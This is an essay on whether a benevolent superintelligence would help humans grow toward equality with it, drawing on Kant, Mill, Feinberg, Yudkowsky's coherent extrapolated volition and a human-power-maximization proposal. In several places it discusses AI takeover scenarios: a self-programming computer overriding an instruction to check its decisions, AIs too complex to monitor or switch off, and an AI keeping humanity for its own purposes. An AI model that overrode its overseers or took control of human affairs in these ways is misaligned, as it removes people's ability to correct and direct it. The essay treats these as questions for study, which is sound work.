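# Would a benevolent superintelligence help humans grow toward equality with it?

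## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked what would happen to humans living alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. Some hold that a machine that cared for humanity would help people grow, by teaching them, enhancing their brains or copying their minds into computers, until they could help direct civilization. Others reply that a lasting gap is unavoidable, or that humans could accept it if the machine ruled well. The worry behind both positions goes back at least to 1970. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that if computers took control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. Minsky added, "If we're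 lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky may not have used those words. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, collected complaints against the article. A scientist behind the robot in the article's title said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations that nobody gave him, and Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. Later historians specifically record Minsky denying only one quotation, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years. Muehlhauser had no copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear whether Minsky also denied the remark about pets.

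The remark has lasted anyway, perhaps because a pet's life is not obviously bad. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) starts with his own two dogs. They eat well, have good healthcare, play and do no work, while their wolf ancestors hunted, formed packs and took risks. A human in the dogs' position might report a contented life, which raises the question of what would distinguish good care from merely keeping someone as a pet.

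Human comfort may be weak evidence that a superintelligence cares about people, because providing it may take few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technologically mature AI would have no use for human labour, and so no motive to exploit people as farmers exploit animals. With a large enough lead, it would also have nothing to fear from them. Supporting them would take a tiny share of the matter and energy within its reach, so even a slight regard for human welfare would be enough. But a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so the essay concludes that humans with a sliver of the resources could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs. A commenter objected that a billionaire could spare a few dollars for any stranger and mostly doesn't, which would make even being kept as pets an optimistic expectation.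 If the essay is right about how little comfort requires, better evidence of care has to come from something that takes more of the AI's resources.

Replying to Kulveit (2025) on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett suggested that a slow and peaceful decline of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people do not generally regret it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the aristocrats had the same kind of minds as the people who overtook them and could join them.

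### The terms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The statistician I. J. Good described a similar idea earlier, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better machine than humans could, and that machine could design a better one still.

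This repeated step is the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes it as a series in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has adequately defended it. The outcome depends heavily on such assumptions. If every generation improves on the last by a tenth, ability grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. If the first redesign adds a tenth of the original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds a fifth. The question of growth toward equality arises even without an explosion, since it requires only a large gap between humans and the AI. Speed still matters because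 an AI may improve faster than the humans who are trying to catch up with it, which is called the moving-target problem.

An aligned AI has the aims that its makers or humanity would want it to have, though a company may want different things from humanity as a whole. In Darrach's account, Minsky thought that there would be no guarantee of such aims unless humans provided one, and that this would be hard to do. Programmers could tell a computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings. But a computer able to write its own programs could, even without malice, write one that overrode the instruction.

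Even a successfully aligned superintelligence might not help humans grow. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* promises a technology "explicitly designed only to serve humanity", but such a technology could serve people well all their lives without making them wiser.

Under stewardship, an AI rules human affairs for the sake of the humans, while under custody it keeps humans for its own purposes, however comfortable their lives. The difference lies in the AI's reasons, and people living under either might not notice it from day to day. Another commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gave a good example of custody without using the word: an AI might preserve humanity to show possible aliens, or its own future versions, that it is a trustworthy trading partner. Humans would then live well for as long as the display was useful to the AI.

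Cognitive uplift is any lasting increase in what a person can understand and do with their mind. It may come from teaching, biology, devices, or whole brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Receiving an answer from an AI is not enough for lasting uplift, because a patient who follows an AI's advice may recover and know no more medicine than before. In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, excerpted on Afflictor's blog page *Marvin Minsky*, Minsky wrote that people would need to change their bodies and brains to lengthen their lives and improve their minds.

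### Three senses of parity

Parity means equality with the AI, but the word covers three conditions that may not occur together: equal ability, the ability to follow and check the AI's decisions, and equal standing in making them. Settling another star system, for example, requires someone to decide what to send, when to send it, and how much of the matter around the star to turn into computers. That last choice directly affects growth, because a mind that outgrows the matter around one star has to wait years for signals from the next.

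Suppose a council makes the decision, and one human member's vote counts as much as the AI's. Her "no" stops the expedition. But she cannot follow the engineering, and reading the forecasts would take her several lifetimes. She has equal standing but neither of the other two kinds of equality.

An auditor might be in a different position. The AI gives him the plan in a form he can work through, and after a year he discovers that it breaks an old promise to leave one planet untouched. He could never have drawn up the plan himself, and nobody has to act on what he found. He can follow and check the decision, but he is not the AI's equal in ability or standing.

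A person can match the AI in ability and still lack standing and the means to check its plans. For example, an enhanced engineer could have designed the whole expedition as well as the AI did, but the AI controls the ships, does not consult her and keeps its data closed. She therefore has no standing, and she cannot check the plan without the data.

These conditions also differ in what they would require. Equal ability might require a new kind of brain, whereas a constitution could in principle give equal standing to people as they are. Muehlhauser quotes a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, which forecast a partnership in which people set the goals and perform the evaluations while computers do the routine work. The people in this partnership have more than equal standing without any change to their minds, even though the computers calculate far better than they do.

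Control over one's own life is a separate matter. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, another LessWrong essay, compares a superintelligence to the laws of physics. Physics carries out everything a person does, yet nobody concludes that the person's decisions belong to physics. Likewise, a human's choices could remain their own even if an AI could foresee them or carry them out.

It is hard to say which choices count as hers when a far stronger mind can reshape her. The essay proposes considering all the life stories she might have lived, setting aside those in which something rewrites her into someone else, and treating what she would decide across the rest as the standard. On this view, too much help from a superintelligence spoils the result because the decision would no longer be mainly hers. A commenter saw a more ordinary danger, that people would defer to the AI and never develop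 the skills they need to decide. Both points bear on uplift, which has to strengthen a mind without taking it over. But a person could fully satisfy the essay's standard and still have no part in the decision about the star system.

### The uplift test

The uplift test is the proposal to judge an AI's care for humans by whether it helps them grow toward parity. The argument for it runs as follows:

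1. Whoever cares for a being that can grow, and that wants to grow, will help it grow.
2. A keeper with other purposes has no such reason to help.
3. So an AI's offer to help humans grow is evidence that it cares for them.

The first premise applies only to those who are able to grow and want to. A dog cannot learn to share in the household's decisions, so an owner who leaves it a dog withholds nothing it could have had. If humans can grow much further than they have, Minsky's comparison fails here, and treating them as well as the best-kept pet would fall short of caring for them. If they cannot, there is nothing for the test to measure. Because the premise excludes people who can grow but do not want to, it does not justify improving anyone against their will.

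People who use the argument tend to conflate two claims. The claim that withholding growth shows a lack of care follows from the first premise alone. If every caring agent helps, an agent that could help and does not is not caring. The other claim, that offering growth shows care, depends on the second premise, because an offer is weak evidence of care if a keeper would make it too.

Some invented numbers illustrate how far the two claims can diverge. Suppose that a caring AI would offer uplift 95 times in 100, and that an AI with purposes of its own would offer it 50 times in 100, perhaps because more capable humans were useful to it. A refusal then divides the odds that the AI cares by ten (5 in 100 against 50 in 100), while an offer less than doubles them. Now suppose that a caring AI makes the offer only 60 times in 100, because it often has good reason to wait, and that a self-interested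 one hardly ever does, say 5 times in 100. An offer now multiplies the odds by twelve, while a refusal cuts them by a little more than half. So someone can accept either claim and reject the other, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

### Who would use the test

Designers could use the argument before an AI has any power. They choose the AI's aims rather than inferring them from its conduct, so they can treat the first premise as a specification. If care includes helping people grow, then an AI built only to keep people safe and content has the wrong aims, or at least incomplete ones. Acting is also easiest at this stage. By Darrach's account, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything society needs to survive.

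Citizens, courts or governments might apply the test later, to an AI that already runs much of their affairs. They would need both claims to infer what it wants from what it does. If they concluded that it was not benevolent, they might be able to do little about it. Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply, and Darrach warned that future computers might be too complex for anyone to monitor. Concluding that the AI was benevolent might not settle the matter either, since some political philosophers hold that the pet of a kind owner is still unfree.

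The question has become more practical since 1970. Microsoft AI now describes superintelligence as a technology it is building, so people are already choosing aims for such systems. Nobody knows how long they have. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. In it, 27 per cent expected this within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected it to take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

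Applying the test starts with asking whether the first premise is true, that caring for a dependent requires helping it grow. The next questions are what an AI would have to aim at for the offer to follow, whether humans could reach parity in any of its senses (by teaching, changes to the living brain or emulation), and whether a person who reached it would still be the same person. These questions have to be answered before judging when an AI might rightly delay or refuse, and how much an offer proves. If parity of ability is out of reach, the remaining question is whether humans could accept permanent inequality under a good ruler, or could share in its decisions without having equal minds.

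## Whether caring for a dependent requires helping it grow

Philosophers have long argued about what good care of children, patients, subjects and animals involves. Their arguments bear directly on the first premise of the uplift test, that anyone who cares for a being will help it grow if it can and wants to. Almost everyone accepts this for children, but it is much less obvious for pets, or for adults whom a wise ruler already keeps safe.

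### Guardians and good despots

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), the philosopher Immanuel Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He thought that most adults were immature and partly to blame for it, since it is convenient to let a book do one's thinking or a doctor choose one's diet. But he also blamed the guardians who take over this work, comparing them to people who make their domesticated animals docile, never let them take a step without leading-strings, and then show them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant wrote that the danger is not so great, because they would learn to walk after a few falls.

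If Kant was right, a dependent's incapacity can be poor evidence that it needs a guardian. He accepted that someone who has never had the chance to think for himself cannot yet do it, but said that his guardians had denied him the chance. An AI would be in the same position as those guardians if it justified making every decision by citing an incompetence that people had developed by relying on it.

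But Kant asked for little active help. He thought people would gradually work their way out of barbarism unless someone deliberately kept them in it, and that they needed only the freedom to argue in public. The ruler he praised, Frederick the Great of Prussia, let his subjects argue about whatever they liked but still required them to obey. A ruler could meet this standard without teaching anyone or giving up any power. The first premise is more demanding, because it requires a carer to help, not just to stop holding people back.

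The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), came closer to the premise. For the sake of argument, he granted his opponents a despot who makes good laws, appoints the best people and taxes lightly. He pointed out that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing, yet would have no more hours in the day than a labourer. He then asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" That question is more relevant to a superintelligence than to any king, because a superintelligence might overcome the practical difficulty Mill described.

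Mill's answer depends on a claim about motivation. He believed that few people will think hard about a question when their conclusions can have no effect, or train for work they have no chance of doing. Under a good despot they would still run their households, and a few would study science. But most would know public affairs only as people know a craft whose tools they have never handled. They would also care less about their country, because they would have nothing to do for it. Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, since it leaves people without the energy to resist a worse ruler later.

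Mill also described the opposite case. *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (Chiu and Taylor, 2011) discusses his praise for peasants who own their land or pay a fixed rent on it. Such a peasant keeps whatever he produces beyond the rent, so he has a reason to plan, save and invest, and Mill believed this made him more intelligent and prudent. He becomes more capable without being lectured, because he makes the decisions and lives with the results.

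Mill probably overstated how much people need a practical reward for thinking. Many people study chess for years even though a phone can beat them, so people will evidently train their minds without hoping to outperform a machine. But a chess player still chooses her own moves, and they affect whether she wins. Someone who could only watch another player move her pieces would be closer to the subjects Mill described.

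Mill believed that educating the people would be the best excuse for a despot's rule. He also thought any real education would make them want to control their own lives, and gave the example of the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who had been taught by Jesuits. A despot who educated people properly would therefore be helping to end his own rule. Chiu and Taylor show that Mill accepted despotism, including colonial rule, only where it was meant to end this way. They think he doesn't fully explain why a despot would do this. Parents usually want their children to manage without them, but rulers often know their subjects less well than parents know their children, and have less sympathy for them.

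### Futures held in trust

The best-known argument that children are owed growth is Joel Feinberg's 1980 case for a child's right to an open future. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) that Feinberg started from rights that only autonomous adults can use, such as the free exercise of religion. A child cannot use these rights yet, but others can violate them in advance. For example, someone who cut off a two-month-old baby's legs would already have violated its right to walk down the pavement, even though it cannot walk yet. Adults must therefore save these rights for the child until it can decide for itself. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) likens this to holding money in escrow, and notes that the trustee in Feinberg's account protects the child's rights partly against the child.

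It is unclear how open the child's future has to be. On a strong reading, adults should preserve as many of the child's future options as possible. On a moderate reading, the child needs a reasonable range of skills and opportunities. On a weak reading, it has a claim only to develop the capacity to make its own decisions. Millum thinks Feinberg's reasoning leads to the strong reading, which he finds implausible. He imagines a mother who takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She closes some options for him, but it would be odd to conclude that she has violated his rights.

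Millum also rejects the inference that because others may not make an autonomous adult's choices for him, they may not make them while he is still a child. On Millum's view, respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what he decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child does not yet have any autonomy to respect.

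Feinberg's right is therefore hard to extend to adults living under an AI. Millum expects most philosophers to accept the weak reading, but it gives most adults no claim to enhancement, because they can already weigh reasons and make decisions. Millum objects to the strong reading because providing every option would ruin parents or exhaust the state. A superintelligence might not have that problem, but even it could not provide every option, because some exclude others. A child who grows up in a closed religious community gains a way of life that outsiders may never be able to share, but loses much of what they have. Similarly, a person with a vastly enlarged mind might no longer enjoy ordinary human company. The moderate reading fits the uplift test best, but as Millum points out, it needs a separate argument about which options people should have.

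### What a carer should want

That argument can begin with *Welfare and Rational Care*, in which the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2002) defines a person's welfare as what one should want for her insofar as one cares about her. If becoming more capable is good for someone, then anyone who cares about her has a reason to want it. The definition may look circular, since caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that care is a psychological state that people can recognize without defining it. We explain why a man wants his friend to do well by saying that he cares about her, but we never explain why he cares about her by saying that he wants her to do well.

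The definition does not settle what is good for people. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on every fact about him and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. They could disagree in the same way about people who wrongly believed they were helping to run their civilization. Darwall's own view is that the best life involves activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth, such as listening to great music or raising children. Growth would benefit people if it let them appreciate more. But people can listen to great music and raise children without being anywhere near an AI's equals, so his view supports some growth but not parity.

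Darwall also separates care from respect. When a toddler refuses broccoli, the refusal matters to the parent only as a sign of what would be good or bad for the child. Once the child becomes a competent agent, her wishes matter in themselves, and a parent who still considers only her good is being paternalistic. An adult's wish to grow or to stay as she is therefore gives others a reason to let her, even if growing would make her no happier or staying the same would deprive her of something good. An AI that cared for adults without respecting them could hold back those who want to grow or push growth on those who don't.

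### Evidence from parenting

Psychologists have studied a related question in families. According to self-determination theory, people need autonomy (feeling that their actions are their own), competence, and close relationships. *A Little Autonomy Support Goes a Long Way* describes parents who support autonomy as taking the child's perspective, avoiding words like "must" and "should", and offering meaningful choices when possible.

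Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, combined the results of 238 studies with 126,423 participants. They found a modest correlation of 0.30 between parents' support for autonomy and children's well-being (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.33). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 in 100 children with above-average support would also have above-average well-being, compared with about 40 in 100 of those with below-average support.

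The correlation does not show that support causes well-being. Cheerful, responsible children may be easier to give choices to, and parents and children share genes that could affect both. Bülow, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal ingredients to parenting teens*, addressed part of this problem by following 159 Dutch parent-adolescent pairs through 100 daily reports. They concluded that warmth and support for autonomy promote well-being in most families. Comparing each teenager's days with one another removes fixed differences between families, but a good day could still put both parent and child in a better mood.

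Other results suggest caution about applying the finding to adults or over long periods. In a meta-analysis of support from other people, Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) found that some effects were weaker in older samples and when more time passed between measurements. For behaviour problems, *Longitudinal Linkages Between Father and Mother Autonomy Support and Adolescent Problem Behaviors* notes that the size of the effect varies widely between studies.

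Supporting autonomy is also different from making someone independent, as *Two Generations of Mother-Child Relationships* points out. A parent can listen, explain and offer choices to a child who remains dependent, and an AI could do the same for adults who never learned anything from it. The results on competence bear more directly on growth. Slemp and colleagues found that support for competence and relationships helped explain how far people's needs were satisfied, even after accounting for support for autonomy. But a person can feel competent at tasks that are trivial for an AI. The research gives some reason to think people do better when those above them treat them as agents, but almost no reason to think they need to become equals.

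### Dependents who will never be equals

Under the first premise, people can love their dogs without making them their equals, because a dog cannot grow that far. If that were the only reason, then once a drug could give dogs human understanding, every owner who refused to use it would count as uncaring.

Some writers come close to accepting this. In *All Together Now* (2008), the futurist George Dvorsky argued that humans should biologically enhance other animals and bring them into human society, an idea often called "uplift" after David Brin's novels. He thought better reasoning would give animals access to the things humans value. In *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009), the bioethicist Sarah Chan argued that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals.

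Humans can ask to become more capable, whereas a dog cannot form the wish. This difference weakens the reverse argument, that we owe dogs no help in growing and so an AI would owe humans none. Supposing that the dog would be grateful afterwards does not help, because the gratitude would belong to a mind that the drug had created. What humans value may also be no part of what is good for a dog.

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs lifelong care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay treats fostering development as part of caring for such a child, but does not make independence the goal. For Sesha, progress may mean a new pleasure or a slightly steadier walk. Good care can therefore include helping someone grow who has no prospect of becoming their carer's equal, and it would be a mistake to judge Sesha's carers by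 whether she was becoming theirs.

Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) considers what enhancement might mean for people with severe cognitive limitations. His earlier book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) suggests a reason to doubt that they would gain much. On his account, a being has a weaker interest in a future benefit when few memories, intentions and other psychological connections link it to the mind that would enjoy the benefit. A person with little memory or foresight might then have only a weak interest in becoming a scholar, however good the scholar's life would be. Most adults could learn a great deal before this became a serious problem, because they would remember wanting to learn it.

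### Children grow up, but humanity may not

One objection to comparing an AI with a parent is that parents know roughly what adults can do and when children reach that stage, so they can plan to hand over control, but nobody has ever seen a human become the equal of a superintelligence. People have praised wisdom throughout recorded history, yet it is hard to show that individuals are wiser now, since better institutions and living conditions might explain most of the improvement in how they behave. Even good institutions never give adults complete freedom in matters that affect others. If humanity is already about as mature as it can be, an AI that waited for it to grow up before handing over control would never do so.

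One reply is that teaching partly creates the normal adulthood that children grow into. For most of history most adults could not read, and no child becomes literate just by getting older. If a school opened near a village where nobody could read, the fact that adults there had always been illiterate would not justify keeping a child at home. McMahan's example of a chimpanzee supports the same conclusion. Gene therapy gives it the mind of a ten-year-old child, and brain damage later takes that mind away. The chimpanzee seems to have suffered a misfortune even though it is still as able as any other chimpanzee, so the norm for a species cannot be the only measure of how well a member is doing. But the school's teachers would know from experience that people can learn to read, and no one has similar experience of humans becoming equal to a superintelligence, so the reply supports trying but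 gives little assurance of success.

Another reply is to define a person as mature enough for a decision if she can foresee its main consequences and does not want to ruin other people's lives. Maturity then comes in degrees and needs no final stage, so an AI could hand over decisions gradually. But someone has to judge who is mature enough, and the judge can keep raising the standard. A fixed age of adulthood, such as eighteen, avoids this problem because parents cannot change it, though it is a crude measure of maturity.

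The objection seriously weakens any claim modelled on Feinberg's, because he relied on the expectation that a child will become an autonomous adult. It matters much less for an adult's own request to learn. She is already autonomous, and respecting what she wants now doesn't require predicting what humanity will become.

### When withholding growth counts against a carer

Refusing or neglecting to help someone grow is evidence of a lack of care only when four conditions hold together:

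1. The dependent can grow. The carer need not know how far, but must have some method that is likely to work.
2. The dependent wants to grow, or would want to after thinking it over with the mind it has now.
3. The carer can bear the cost. A parent who cannot afford music lessons is not uncaring, whereas an AI with the resources of a whole star system could rarely use this excuse for refusing to teach.
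4. No stronger reason stands against it, such as a serious risk that the person would use her new abilities to harm others.

Kant would have objected to making so much depend on what people want. He thought a person could postpone his own enlightenment for a time, but that renouncing it altogether violated the rights of mankind, especially if he also renounced it for later generations. The second condition does let an adult refuse help for life, but not on behalf of her grandchildren. So if an AI stopped offering help because one generation had declined, it would be withholding growth from the next.

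The fourth condition is the easiest to abuse, because a guardian can always claim that growth is too dangerous. Mill faced a similar problem with temporary dictators. He accepted them in an extreme emergency, but only if they used all of their power to remove the obstacles to the people's freedom. By that standard, an AI that withheld growth because of some danger would also have to work to remove that danger.

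## What an AI would have to aim at for the offer to follow

Designers who wanted an AI to help people grow would have to give it an aim that leads it to do so. Telling it to obey people would not be enough, because people sometimes ask for one thing when they want another. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a small example of this problem and develops it into an aim for a superintelligence.

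### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

A helper could give Fred box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or open both boxes and let him look. She could also let him make the mistake, so that he learns to choose more carefully next time. Only this last option is meant to make Fred a better chooser, and the helper cannot tell from his volition whether to take it. The same problem arises when Yudkowsky extends the idea from a box to the future of humanity.

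On harder questions, the AI has to predict what a much-changed Fred would want. Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what humanity as a whole would want after four changes:

1. People know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
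2. They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the AI discounts his wish to kill.
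4. They have grown up further together. The AI models people arguing with and influencing one another, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

The AI then looks for wishes that agree, weighing how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

Yudkowsky names three things that can make the result unreliable. Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would agree once he heard the explanation, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance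 he would find the wish incomprehensible.

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the wishes of people's future selves count for less the more remote those selves are, and wishes for something to happen lose more weight than wishes to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. A veto rules out a small part of the future and leaves the rest open, whereas a command commits everyone to one path. Applied to growth, the rules would more readily protect people's chance to become far more capable than push them to take it. Later in the same paper, however, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the starting procedure because he feared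 they would make it too hard to change.

Yudkowsky calls that procedure an initial dynamic, meaning that it runs first and can replace itself. It is mainly meant to work out what people would want in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution or another kind of AI. If they would want no such system, it shuts down. He refused to write in even a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. His design therefore contains no instruction to uplift anyone either.

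### Two readings of the proposal

When a reader asked how the extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI estimates what would happen if someone gave that mind new knowledge, had it think for a year, and asked its opinion after fifty years of growing up. On this reading, all the growth happens in the model. The real person can go on without changing while the AI acts on the opinion of the more mature version it modeled.

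Other passages make real growth part of the plan. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV will give humanity a "breathing space to grow up", and guesses that people would want it to help in emergencies but not to do humanity's work for them. He also expects "an intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system" once people can handle it. This needs no extra rule because people's present decisions always count for something in the extrapolation, and the AI overrides them when their future selves would be horrified. As people grow wiser, their decisions come closer to those they would make on reflection, until their votes decide the outcome. Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they need to work out their own philosophies.

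Suppose a company wants to take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into computers, and most people would vote for this today. The AI models what humanity would think after fifty more years of learning and finds strong agreement that it would be a terrible mistake. On either reading, the AI stops the company.

Either kind of AI could have made the decision about Mercury, but they would act differently afterwards. Suppose someone proposes dismantling Venus. On the first reading, the AI consults its model again. After a century of good decisions, people may be no better at judging such proposals, yet the AI has done everything its aim requires. On the second reading, the AI blocks the demolition because nobody could undo it, and people keep arguing about what planets are for. Suppose their votes on such questions match the model's verdict 60% of the time at first and 95% of the time after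 fifty years. Overriding them would then change very little, so in effect they would be deciding for themselves.

A weakness of the second reading is that the switchover depends on people growing, but the AI would help them grow only if their extrapolated wishes included such help. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want room to grow, but he leaves the outcome open, and growth could be compulsory rather than offered. He suggests that future humanity might require every six-year-old to develop the mind of an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to become next. He also mentions uploading everyone into computers, whether they like it or not, as an outcome that might horrify people today.

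It would also be hard to judge when people were ready. If the AI compares their votes with its own model, someone who develops in a direction it did not predict may look immature. Yudkowsky partly answers this in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He says that where the extrapolation could end in several places, the AI should keep acceptable paths open and not choose among them.

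A commenter on Arbital's page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* raised the related worry that a vastly improved self might consider the original person's life hopeless. The commenter suggested giving the improved self only knowledge and skills that the real person could acquire with enough time and resources. This would bring the two readings closer together, because the AI would then consult only people whom the living could become.

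### Growing into Minds

Yudkowsky stated his own preference more plainly in a later essay, *Amputation of Destiny*. It criticizes the Culture, Iain M. Banks's fictional society of contented humans under superintelligent machines called Minds. He thought it obvious that the humans ought to grow into Minds themselves. He wanted them to do so at a "eudaimonic rate", a pace of increasing intelligence that keeps life good along the way.

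He also wanted no superior mind to take over humans' story in the meantime. He asked readers to imagine that they already had health, long life and the promise of growth, and asked whether they would also want new superintelligences on the same playing field. He thought people might prefer to remain the main characters, and he did not think small jobs that a Mind could do better would make up for losing that role. His solution was to build the first superintelligence without consciousness, if possible, so that it would be a powerful tool and not a new kind of person. Existing humans could then grow up and decide which other minds to create.

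Yudkowsky admitted that such preferences do not settle the question. One commenter pointed out that among six billion people, someone will want to grow extremely fast. The first person to become a Mind would then overshadow everyone else, much as an artificial one would have. A speed limit would prevent this, but only by holding one person back because others were not ready. Yudkowsky's two wishes are therefore compatible only if people choose to grow at similar speeds, or if those who get ahead stay out of the others' affairs.

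Even here he did not propose making growth part of the AI's aim. He presented CEV as a way to avoid settling moral questions on everyone's behalf, and he apparently considered this one of those questions.

Yudkowsky later became more doubtful about using CEV at all. Arbital presents it as the ideal aim for a superintelligence, but only for designers who are extremely confident that they can align one with a complicated target. It recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task. In a note added in 2023 and signed with his initials, he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even with a long time to deliberate.

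The note responds to a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes, a negotiation in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the other 99 per cent, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do better to hand the whole future to the 1 per cent in exchange for being spared. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could miss this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to implement CEV. If he was right, some cognitive uplift might have to come before CEV, in which case people could not wait for a CEV-guided AI to provide it.

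### Obedience and welfare

An AI that simply obeyed people's stated wishes would help anyone who asked to grow. It would respect adults in Darwall's sense by treating their wishes as mattering in themselves. But people can ask only for what they have thought of, so Fred might never ask to study subjects he has not heard of. Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. He imagines a genie that warns Fred his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred orders it to. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him.

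An AI that maximized welfare would give less weight to what people ask for, and whether it helped them grow would depend on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, the AI would have to compare the resources needed to help someone grow with those needed to please her directly, and it could easily choose to please her directly. A broader list of goods would favor growth more. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena, who counted activity, health and strength as good in themselves, alongside pleasure and many other things. An AI using his list would have some reason to develop people's abilities, but it would stop as soon as its effort could do more good elsewhere, which might happen long before people reached parity with it in any sense.

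### Maximizing human power

Another approach gives the AI no opinion about what people want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that increases the range of goals people could reach if they chose to. They measure one person's power, W, in bits:

W = log₂ (V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + V₃^ζ + …)

Each V is the probability that she would reach a particular goal if she had it, and ζ is a number greater than 1, which gives reliable outcomes more weight. With ζ set to 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses has four outcomes, each reachable with 50 per cent probability, which gives log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

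The AI combines each person's W by trying to minimize the sum of 1/2^W across everyone. Two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, her term alone rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much the other gains. The AI therefore has no incentive to take away one person's last real choice for another's benefit.

This aim gives the AI a strong reason to improve people's thinking, if it can. In the model, people with a lower rationality score, β, are more likely to pick the wrong option from a long menu. The best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With ζ at 2, that is about 6 options for someone whose β is 2 and about 19 for someone whose β is 3. By the formula for W, raising a person's β from 2 to 3 increases their power from about 1.1 bits to about 2.4.

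But the AI could also increase a person's power by doing things for her. Heitzig and Potham tested their method in a small simulated grid, where a locked door kept a human from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without being told which square the human wanted to reach. This let the human go anywhere without learning how to open doors.

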